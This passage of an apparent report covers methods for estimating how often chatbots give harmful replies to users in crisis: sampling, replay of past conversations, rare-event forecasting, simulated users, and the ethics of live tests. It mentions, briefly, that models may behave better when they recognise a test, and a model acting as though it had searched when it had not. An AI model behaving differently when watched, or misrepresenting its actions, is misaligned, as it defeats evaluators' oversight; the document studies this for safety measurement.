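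YouTube estimated that 0.18% of views in the first quarter of 2021 were of videos that broke its rules, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Without access to the underlying data, Barnett worked through a hypothetical day with 4,000 reviews and a true rate of 0.2%. The lowest-risk stratum contained 80% of views and still received about half of the reviews. Stratifying gave a standard error of 0.054 points, compared with 0.071 for a random sample of the same size. This modest gain suggests that a developer shouldn't expect stratification to make up for very few reviews.

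Published examples of oversampling by chatbot developers are harder to find. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that OpenAI selects past conversations uniformly at random to replay with a new model. Their graders found undesired mental health responses from GPT-5.4 in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT use, so a uniform sample of 100,000 replies would contain about five. They suggest stratified sampling with a correction for bias as a future improvement for the rarest failures.

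### Importance sampling and unstable weights

A developer can also give every conversation its own probability of selection, for example in proportion to a risk score, instead of forming a few strata. This is a form of importance sampling, and the same inverse-probability weights correct for it. Pinterest samples this way every day, with probabilities based on views multiplied by a risk score. A small constant in the formula gives every item some chance of selection, because no weight can correct for items that reviewers could never see. Dobi and colleagues report that the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as large as when Pinterest sampled by views alone.

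A few conversations can acquire weights large enough to dominate the estimate. Suppose a suicidal user writes a veiled goodbye, and the classifier scores it as harmless, so the conversation has a one-in-50,000 chance of selection. If it enters the sample and a reviewer recognizes the goodbye, it counts as 50,000 cases. In a million conversations, that one message would raise the estimated prevalence by five percentage points.

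Dobi and colleagues simulated sampling from 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violations. Multiplying each item's sampling probability by its risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Using the fourth power of the score instead filled a fifth of the sample with violations, but the interval became 2.9 times wider than with the plain score. They recommend favoring risky items only as strongly as needed to find enough violations.

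To detect unstable weights, Pinterest monitors the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With equal weights, the effective sample size equals the number of reviews. In the fourth-power simulation, it fell to about 1% of that number. But an estimate can be imprecise even when the effective sample size is high. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate, the estimates stayed essentially unbiased and the effective sample size hardly changed, yet the interval became 63% wider because the sample contained fewer violations. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations.

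Importance sampling can also help with rare replies. A chatbot's replies vary by chance, so the same message may get a good answer one time and a harmful one another time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama 3.1 8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable reply. With 10,000 attempts at each request, it complied harmfully at least once with 74% of them.

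To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of each model that gave harmful replies more often, and weighted each reply as follows:

weight = (probability of the reply from the original model) / (probability of the same reply from the altered model)

A reply that is 50 times as likely from the altered model counts as a fiftieth of a reply. With this weighting, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. A developer could use the method to learn how often a model would respond badly to a particular message from someone in crisis. The developer would still have to find realistic messages, and the estimate for one message may not hold for another, since even harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders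 of magnitude.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

A classifier can label every conversation, while people can label only a few. The machine's labels are plentiful but may be biased, and the human labels are more trustworthy but give a noisy estimate. Prediction-powered inference combines them by using the human labels to measure the machine's average error:

estimate = (average machine label over all conversations) + (average of human label − machine label over the reviewed ones)

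In the example, the classifier flags 0.20% of conversations. It wrongly flags 1,400 and misses 100, so the average correction is −0.13 points, which gives the right answer of 0.07%. As long as the developer chooses the reviewed conversations at random, the estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor. (This assumes that the human labels are correct.)

But it isn't necessarily precise. With 2,000 random reviews, the standard error would be 0.087 points, worse than the 0.059 from ignoring the machine labels, because most of the flags are wrong. If each flagged conversation were labeled with a realistic probability of 0.3 instead of 1, the standard error would fall to 0.051. Stratified sampling using only the flag achieved 0.024. For events this rare, choosing which conversations people read improves precision more than adding machine labels to a random sample.

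Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combine the two ideas in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They apply the correction separately within each stratum, and expect this to help when the machine's accuracy varies between strata. It does vary in the example, where the classifier is wrong about 70% of flagged conversations and about 0.01% of the rest.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, go further and send people the items the model is least certain about. If the model's uncertainty is accurate, this resembles Neyman allocation with each conversation as its own stratum. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) points out that the intervals can become very wide if the uncertainty is inaccurate. If a model were confidently wrong about veiled messages, people would rarely see them, and each one they did see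 would carry a huge weight in the estimate.

Researchers are still working on this weakness. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) uses data to determine how far to rely on the uncertainty scores. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, 2026) compares simpler methods with one that keeps updating its choices, using eight datasets, and finds that the extra flexibility sometimes reduced precision.

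Results for common outcomes may not carry over to rare ones. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that its method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines, compared with 742 for the next best method. But 55% of the headlines were misinformation, and the target was an interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide would not be useful for estimating a prevalence of 0.07%.

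### Reusing labels across live tests

Pinterest has adapted machine labels to live tests. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe a system that covers about 100 experiments a day without labeling new content for each one:

1. A language model labels a sample from the whole platform.
2. For each range of risk scores, the system estimates the share of items that belong to a given category.
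3. In each test group, it counts the views in every score range, multiplies them by these shares and adds up the results.

In one test, language-model labels for each group gave prevalences of 3.83% and 3.67%, which were not significantly different. The new system estimated a relative reduction of 4.2%, which was significant because the daily differences were consistently in the same direction. In another test, Pinterest had removed items with high scores in two categories. Direct labeling showed reductions of 19% and 24%, but the system estimated 27% and 36%. Its estimates depend entirely on the scores, so it may exaggerate the effect of a change that acts on the scores directly.

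A chatbot developer would face a more serious version of this problem. A picture on Pinterest is the same whichever test group sees it, but the candidate model writes its own replies. If its style lowered the risk scores of undesired responses, as in the earlier example of a warmer model, the daily differences would be consistent but wrong. The developer would need to calculate the shares separately for each model from human labels and, because the harm is rare, would have to oversample flagged conversations for labeling.

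Weighting does not correct mistakes in the human labels. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%, up from 0.06% to 0.07% the quarter before. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work, which affected how they labeled the samples. Such content is about as rare as the at-risk users in the worked example, and the change in labeling shifted its measured prevalence by more than the difference many developers would hope to detect between two models.

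### Enrolling only users already known to be at risk

If a test contains too few relevant conversations for extra review to help, a developer can use conversations from before the test to identify at-risk users, then randomly assign only those users to the candidate or the current model. As calculated earlier, detecting a rise in undesired responses from 10% to 15% takes about 680 at-risk users per group, so the developer could enrol that many instead of about a million.

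Medical researchers call this enrichment. The US drug regulator, the FDA, published guidance on it in 2019, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness*. BioPharm International (2019) quotes the definition, which begins with "the prospective use of any patient characteristic to select a study population". The aim is to choose people in whom an effect, if there is one, is easier to detect. For example, a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks might enrol people who have already had serious heart problems. Choosing high-risk patients leaves the relative effect of a treatment unchanged but makes the absolute effect larger, as Contract Pharma explains. In the chatbot example, the relative rise is 50% either way, but the absolute rise is 5 percentage points among at-risk users and 0.0035 points among all users.

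Enrichment exposes no more at-risk people to the candidate than an ordinary test would. An ordinary test with 970,000 users per group would also give the candidate to about 680 at-risk people, along with some 969,000 others who contribute almost nothing to the comparison. But with enrichment, the developer selects people because they are vulnerable, which raises separate ethical questions.

In practice, the test would need more than 680 people per group. Someone who showed signs of crisis last month may not do so again during the test. If only half of those enrolled had a sensitive conversation, the rates would be 5% and 7.5%, and the developer would need about 1,470 people per group. If everyone at risk had such a conversation but only 39% of those enrolled were at risk, as with the classifier in the earlier screening example, the developer would need about 1,900 per group. The developer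 of a chatbot with a million weekly users might need several months to find enough people to enrol.

The result would also not cover at-risk users whom the developer had not identified. Suppose the developer can identify 60% of at-risk users in advance. The candidate responds to them exactly as well as the current model does, perhaps because they tend to mention suicide explicitly and its training covered such messages. Among the other 40%, who only hint at their distress or are in their first crisis, undesired responses rise from 10% to 20%. The rate among all at-risk users therefore rises from 10% to 14%, but an enriched test of any size would show no difference.

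Drug trials that select patients by a biological marker have a similar problem. According to Pink Sheet's *Enriched Trials Not Just About Marker-Positive Patients, FDA Says*, draft FDA guidance advised collecting some data on patients without the marker, unless there was clear evidence the drug would not work in them. A chatbot developer could likewise enrol most of the identified users and a small random share of everyone else, then use inverse-probability weights to estimate the effect on the whole population.

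With 100,000 other users per group, the test would include about 28 unidentified at-risk users for each model. The developer would expect about three undesired responses from the current model and six from the candidate, too few to establish that the rate had doubled. But if the candidate gave undesired responses to half of its 28 users, the total would be about 14, and the developer would probably notice.

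## What can be learned before vulnerable users meet the new model?

Any live test gives the candidate model to some at-risk users before the developer knows how it responds to them. Offline evaluations don't expose users to the model, and the developer doesn't have to wait for rare cases to occur. But someone has to choose or invent the conversations, and that choice affects what the results can show about real use.

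### Tests on deliberately difficult conversations

The simplest approach is to collect conversations that earlier models handled badly, have the candidate model write the next reply in each, and grade the replies. Failures are common in such conversations, so even a small set is informative. If the current model fails in 8% of them and the candidate in 12%, about 880 conversations per model give 80% power to detect the difference. In the worked example, a live test needed 1.1 million users per group to detect the same 50% relative increase.

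When it updated GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three categories. Automated graders graded 92% of the updated model's replies on mental health as meeting the company's standards, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI also estimated how much the replies changed in live traffic and had clinicians compare the updated model's responses with GPT-4o's.

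| Category | Compliant replies in the test, August → October | Fall in undesired responses, test | Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | Fall compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) |

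The test and live-traffic columns both use the August version as their baseline. In two of the three categories, the measured improvement was larger in the test than in live traffic, so a developer can't assume that even the percentage reduction will carry over to real use. The live figure for self-harm also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

OpenAI did not publish how often the clinicians judged each model's responses undesired, so outsiders can't calculate the uncertainty in the 39% reduction exactly. Assuming GPT-4o wrote half of the 677 mental health responses and the clinicians judged 40% of those undesired, the 95% interval would run from about 23% to 51%.

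OpenAI built these sets of conversations around cases in which its existing models had fallen short, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A failure rate of 8% therefore doesn't mean that 8% of at-risk users receive an undesired response. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, found far higher failure rates on test sets than in 20,000 real conversations. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot, led that study and has an interest in the conclusion, but a set of hard cases should produce more failures than ordinary conversations do.

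Building a set from one model's failures also favors the next model. Suppose two models each fail in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, and both fail in 40. On a set made from the current model's 100 failures, the current model would fail every time and the candidate only 40% of the time, although they are equally safe overall. The set would omit the 60 conversations in which only the candidate fails. This bias may explain part of the rise from 27% to 92%, since the August version was probably among the models whose failures OpenAI collected. A developer can reduce the bias by adding difficult conversations chosen without regard to how either model answered them.

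Test sets can also be too small. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first results from dedicated tests for users under 18. On eating disorders, 80.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, compared with 63.5% for the model it replaced, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences. At the usual 5% threshold, this gap would be significant with more than about 50 independent conversations per model. If OpenAI used that threshold, the set was too small to detect any but a very large deterioration.

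Newer sets include less obvious cases. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used conversations that typically reveal an intention to self-harm only when read as a whole.

### Replaying past conversations

To estimate how often failures will occur in ordinary use, OpenAI replays ordinary conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete everything after it.
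2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that the developer is not yet tracking.
4. Grade every reply, using fixed instructions for each category of misbehavior. The share of failing replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the model's real replies in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

The method was tested on about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. The 20 categories include self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. The mental health category covers replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

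OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. When a rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Tests on difficult conversations did so in 7 of 13 (54%), only slightly better than chance.

However, none of those 13 cases involved the three categories most relevant to at-risk users. The comparison left out mental health and emotional reliance, and the self-harm rate never changed by as much as 1.5-fold. Williams and colleagues do report GPT-5.4 forecasts for all three categories. They finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The table gives undesired replies per 100,000.

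| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three categories, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would have given a better estimate than the forecast. The error for mental health could be due to chance, since 3.1 in 100,000 is only about six failures in the roughly 200,000 conversations replayed. The error for emotional reliance is too large to be due to chance. A developer comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's actual rate would have expected a slight improvement, but the rate then rose two and a half times.

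The largest error was a 21-fold underestimate. The forecast was that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it did so in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI expects to reduce such errors through better engineering, but until it does, a surprising forecast may reflect a fault in the replay software.

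OpenAI says that in its experiments replay could not be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. GPT-5.4's rate of undesired mental health replies was about ten times that, so replay can detect such replies. Comparing two models takes much more data. To detect a rise from 5.2 to 7.8 in 100,000 with 80% power, a developer would need to replay about 1.5 million messages with each model if it treated the two sets of replies as independent. Replaying that many messages takes a lot of computing but puts no users at risk.

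Some people are missing from the sample because OpenAI replays only the conversations of users who let it use their data to improve its models. OpenAI also excludes temporary chats, which someone might choose because they want to talk about suicide.

Models rarely recognize replay as a test, which is an advantage because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. It labeled nearly 100% of traditional tests correctly. But those traditional tests covered subjects such as coding, mathematics and deception, so the results do not show how easily a model would recognize a test about suicide.

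Outside researchers can use a version of the method. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. But as noted earlier, a sample that size would contain only about five undesired mental health replies from GPT-5.4. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample has relatively few of the long exchanges in which delusions can grow. People who agree to publish their chats may also avoid mentioning a crisis.

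### Having both models answer the same conversations

Many errors in the replay software affect both models, so a developer can partly cancel them by replaying the current model as well. For self-harm, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was higher than GPT-5.2's actual rate, which suggested that the new model would do worse. But when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2 too, its simulated rate was 6.2 in 100,000, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5.4. Comparing the two replays correctly predicted an improvement.

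Testing both models on the same conversations also prevents one from getting harder cases by chance. In an invented example, the current model gives an undesired response in 10% of 1,000 conversations with at-risk users, and the candidate does so in 15% of the same conversations.

| | Candidate's reply acceptable | Candidate's reply undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's reply acceptable | 830 | 70 |
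| Current model's reply undesired | 20 | 80 |

The models get the same grade in 910 conversations, which reveal nothing about which model is worse. The evidence comes from the other 90, in which the candidate fails 70 times and the current model 20 times. The number of conversations needed for 80% power is approximately:

n = 7.84 × (share in which only one model fails − difference²) / difference²

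n = 7.84 × (0.09 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 274

Without pairing, the developer would need about 680 conversations for each model. How much pairing reduces this number depends on how often the models fail in the same conversations. If their failures were unrelated, the models would share only 15 failures instead of 80, and the formula would again give about 680.

Comparing two models' replies to the same messages may do little to narrow the margin of error for rare failures, because replies vary by chance and the models may seldom fail on the same message. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that accounting for this pairing hardly changed the margins of error when it compared replayed replies with the original ones.

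Even without a gain in precision, replay avoids post-treatment bias, because the user wrote every message before the candidate took part.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI replayed both Sol and GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.5. It forecast that the rate of undesired mental health replies would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI used a lenient 10% threshold and did not correct for testing several categories.

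The 0.03% for GPT-5.5 is also about six times the rate that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 may really have been worse, since 82.0% of its replies in simulated mental health conversations were acceptable, compared with 98.5% for GPT-5.4. But OpenAI had changed its replay software in the meantime, so the 0.03% may not be comparable with the earlier rate.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

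Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to estimate the risk of failures that the test itself may not contain. The method starts from each message's probability of getting a harmful reply, which a developer can estimate by generating many replies to it. The highest probability among a million messages will usually be greater than the highest among a thousand, and the researchers found that it tends to grow in a predictable way. Their method has four steps:

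1. For each test message, estimate the probability p of a harmful reply.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous messages.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = a × score + b, where 1/n is the share of messages with at least that score.
4. Set n to the number of messages expected after release, find the score from score = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−score)).

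The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The researchers assume the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three patterns possible under the theory.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 messages from people in crisis. One message in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. A line through these two points predicts a chance of about 2% for the most dangerous of 100,000 messages and about 5% for the most dangerous of a million. Even if each of 100,000 messages had only a 0.001% chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply would be 63%.

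Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts that are too low are a concern because they make a model seem safer than it is. Even a forecast within a factor of ten is imprecise, since a forecast of 2% could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.2% to 20%.

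The method assumes that messages after release will be similar to those in the test. If the test contains only short, explicit statements about suicide, the line can't predict what will happen in a 300-message conversation about a conspiracy. The forecast also depends on just ten messages, so one unusual message can change it considerably.

Applying the method to mental health would also require a classifier to grade the replies. If the classifier wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 1,000, every message would seem to have at least a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful reply, so the developer could not measure the smaller probabilities that the forecast depends on.

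### Simulated users

Replay stops after the candidate writes one reply. Tests with simulated users continue the conversation, with another language model playing the user and responding to the candidate. OpenAI announced mental health evaluations of this kind in February 2026.

Tests with simulated users can give a different result from tests on fixed conversations. When OpenAI tested the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol on fixed self-harm conversations, the share of acceptable replies barely changed, from 93.7% to 93.4%. With simulated users, as described earlier, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules tripled. The fault may appear only as a conversation develops, but the two tests also use different scenarios, which could explain the difference.

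*SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots, describes a chatbot that correctly advised a simulated patient to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the patient played down the symptom without adding any medical information. A chatbot might make the same mistake with a suicidal user who takes back what they said. A test that graded only the first reply would count such a conversation as a success.

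Researchers can also control how a simulated user behaves. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians designed scenarios that branch at chosen points. The simulated teenager accepts an offer of help in one branch and refuses it in another. Other branches vary how much the teenager reveals, or how they react when the chatbot sets a limit. The case stays the same, so researchers can see how the chatbot responds to each behavior. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), simulated patients repeatedly ask for reassurance in different words, without trying to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules.

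The results are only as realistic as the simulated users. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that simulated patients with depression were wordier and less varied than real ones, and that their mood improved more quickly. A chatbot tested on them might appear to comfort people who would have felt better whatever it wrote. How researchers set up the simulation mattered more than which language model played the patient, so using a newer model may not solve the problem. OpenAI's adversarial simulated users may instead make a chatbot look worse than it would with real users.

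Real conversations could make the simulations more realistic, but *DelusionEval* (2026) points out that several earlier tests with simulated delusions did not use any.

### Harm that builds over weeks

In replay, the candidate continues a conversation that the current model helped to shape. OpenAI samples individual messages, so a long conversation is more likely to be selected than a short one. As a result, the candidate will sometimes respond to a user whose delusion is already elaborate. The developer can then see whether the candidate challenges the delusion at that point, but not whether it would have encouraged the delusion from the start.

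Testing a candidate model on replayed conversations from the current model can make a harmful candidate look much safer than it is. Suppose both models have a 0.5% chance of endorsing a user's delusion in any reply that follows a sound one. After a reply that endorses the delusion, the chance that the next reply does too is 50% for the current model and 95% for the candidate. In a very long conversation, the current model would endorse the delusion in about 1% of its replies and the candidate in about 9%. But in replayed conversations, the candidate would nearly always follow a sound reply from the current model, so the forecast for the candidate would be only 1.4%.

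A candidate model could also become slightly more agreeable with each reply, even if no single reply broke the developer's standard. Williams and colleagues' graders assessed only the final reply in each conversation, so they could miss this pattern.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is some evidence that simulating one reply is enough, but many of their categories, such as invented facts and sexual content, can occur in a single reply. Emotional reliance usually takes longer to develop, and the forecast of it for GPT-5.4 had the third-largest error of the 20 categories, though faults in the replay software could also explain that error.

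Longer simulations might help, but published ones can be very short compared with the conversations that cause concern. *SIM-UT* allowed the simulated user up to ten turns, while the 19 chat histories described earlier averaged more than 20,000 messages. A developer could start from a long stored conversation, have a simulated user continue it for another hundred messages, and grade the whole exchange. The result would depend on how well a language model can imitate, for example, someone who has barely slept for a week and returns every night with new suspicions about the neighbors.

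## Is it acceptable to test on vulnerable users?

Enriched enrolment would let a developer compare two models with about 1,400 at-risk users instead of about two million ordinary ones, but it would select those people because they are vulnerable. If the candidate model raised the rate of undesired responses from the illustrative 10% to 15%, about 34 more of the 680 people assigned to it would receive one. If the developer excluded at-risk users from the test and released the candidate to everyone, the same increase would affect the 28,000 people a week calculated earlier. This comparison favors testing only if the developer would otherwise release the model and would act on a bad result.

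Excluding vulnerable users also protects fewer people than it seems to. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* points out that suicidal thoughts fluctuate, so someone who is not suicidal when they join a trial may become suicidal within days. In the earlier example, 60% of the 70 at-risk users in each group had shown signs before the test. Excluding those users would leave 28 at-risk users in each group, still exposed to the candidate but too few to reveal much about it.

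Medical researchers have the same problem. *How the risk of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury is assessed*, a 2026 review of trials of treatments for depression in young people, found that 55% of the trials excluded participants considered at risk, and fewer than half described any monitoring of risk during the trial. Many specialists think such exclusions are wrong. *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts about studies that follow people through phones and wearable devices. Of the 21 who answered, 19 opposed excluding anyone just for being at high risk.

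There is some evidence that suicidal people can safely take part in research. The protocol of a Dutch prevention trial, *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)*, cites a 2017 study by Huisman and Kerkhof, which found that including them did not increase suicides or attempts. But people in clinical research have usually agreed to take part, and staff know who they are, neither of which is normally true in a live test.

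### When is a random test justified?

Medical ethicists often require equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, acknowledge that many ethicists would consider it unethical to assign people to a treatment already known to be inferior to standard care. For a chatbot, the uncertainty has to be about which model is better for at-risk users. A developer might expect a candidate model to please most people but not know how it responds to delusions. It could reduce that uncertainty with offline tests first. If simulated conversations then showed that failures had tripled, as they did for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, a reviewer could reasonably demand an explanation before anyone at risk used the model.

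Both options being tested must also be acceptable. Several specialists oppose giving people at significant risk of suicide a placebo alone. A German trial, *Does lithium reduce acute suicidal ideation and behavior*, avoided this by giving all patients their usual treatment and adding either lithium or a placebo. A chatbot test could similarly give both groups the same crisis safeguards, whichever model they use.

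Clinical trials often have an independent data and safety monitoring board. In *Treating repetitive suicidal intrusions using eye movements*, a trial with suicidal patients, the board reviews safety data as they accumulate and advises the researchers. Nock and colleagues' panel disagreed about whether studies that only observe people need a board. About a fifth wanted one for every such study, and nearly half wanted one only when researchers recruit people because they are at high risk. An enriched live test recruits people for that reason and also changes what they receive, so the case for a board is stronger than in a study that only observes.

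The board would need a stopping rule. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a test of at-risk users would stop after an average of about 100 users per group if the candidate tripled undesired responses, but only after about 600 if it increased them by 50%. Some events are too serious to wait for a statistical threshold. If a person registered in the Dutch trial dies by suicide, the researchers must report the death to the ethics committee and assess whether it is linked to the study.

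People in danger also need help during the test. Most of Nock and colleagues' panel wanted researchers to respond within 12 hours of learning that a participant was at imminent risk. They considered automated messages sufficient for low or moderate risk, but wanted staff to contact anyone at high risk, unless the participants were anonymous. Half supported asking the police for a welfare check, and some considered this a last resort because it can endanger the person.

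ChatGPT usually responds to suicidal intent by referring people to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A developer could arrange human contact far more easily for the 1,400 people in a test than for the 1.2 million who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. People in the test would then receive better care than other users, which is a good reason to arrange the contact. However, it might make the test results look better than those after release.

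### Consent and the Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread through a social network. It hid some of friends' positive posts from one group and some of friends' negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Among people who were shown fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points.

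The results appeared in the journal PNAS in June 2014 and caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the two main complaints were that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Two of the three researchers had been at Cornell University, but its review board decided the study fell outside its responsibility because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes.

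In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that informed consent and a chance to opt out are usually best practice under the Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with people. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the rule. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with those principles.

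The tiny average effect is a weak defense. Anyone who used Facebook in English could be selected, so the participants probably included people with depression. An average change of 0.1 points doesn't rule out a much larger effect on them. This concern is stronger for a chatbot, because it replies directly to what a person has confided. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* considers the risk of ordinary A/B tests minimal, but advises researchers to take the lack of consent into account when the topic is sensitive.

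A person in a psychotic episode may be unable to consent to a test, and a consent request that appears just after someone mentions suicide could frighten them away. A developer could instead ask all adult users in advance whether they would try unreleased models, and let them change their minds at any time. Nock and colleagues' panel agreed unanimously that participants should know who will see their data, that their answers may trigger a response, and that they should not rely on the study to keep them safe. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the developer would learn less about those who refuse. Another common solution is to tell people afterwards, but this could distress someone who learns that they confided in the worse model.

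### Is a test worse than an untested release?

Meyer and colleagues reply that companies and hospitals routinely impose untested policies on everyone without asking for consent either. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by printing safety precautions on doctors' badges or on posters. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, people rated the badges 3.9, the posters 4.4, and an experiment comparing them 2.7. In the four experiments where the researchers analyzed written comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained about the lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone.

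*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation, that people may object to an experiment because they object to one of the policies it tests. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that might serve them either food, even if none of them object to experiments in general. When the researchers compared the tests in seven of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios with an estimate of each person's less preferred policy, the aversion to experiments disappeared.

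Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the test scored lower on average than people's less preferred policy. About a quarter of participants objected to the test but to neither policy. Yet 37% ranked the test as the best option, so the public is divided. Mazar and colleagues later concluded from new studies that aversion to experiments does not generalize. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that those studies had changed too many details at once to support that conclusion.

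Meyer and colleagues' argument is good against a developer that releases a model to everyone instead of testing it, since users consent to neither and the release exposes far more people. But it doesn't justify every live test. It assumes that neither option is known to be worse and that people would accept either, and few would accept a model that endorses delusions. A developer can also delay the release until it has better offline evidence, which exposes nobody. The argument also doesn't cover enrichment, which singles out people in crisis in a way that a policy for everyone doesn't.

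### The privacy cost of identifying people at risk

A developer has to infer which users are at risk before it can include, exclude or protect them. The hypothetical classifier from the earlier screening example would flag about 1.3 million of 800 million users. Roughly 800,000 of those flagged would not be at risk, but each could have a record suggesting psychosis or suicidal intent. Classifying people by their conversations from before the test avoids statistical bias, but it requires the developer to search those conversations and link the result to an account.

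Such a record could do harm if it leaked or if the company used it for another purpose. In August 2025, OpenAI said that staff review conversations in which users plan to harm others and may refer imminent threats to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI has since announced a feature that lets adults choose someone to be notified when they may need support. People who fear that a confession will reach their family or the police may stop confiding, and the developer would then see fewer signs of crisis even if crises were just as common.

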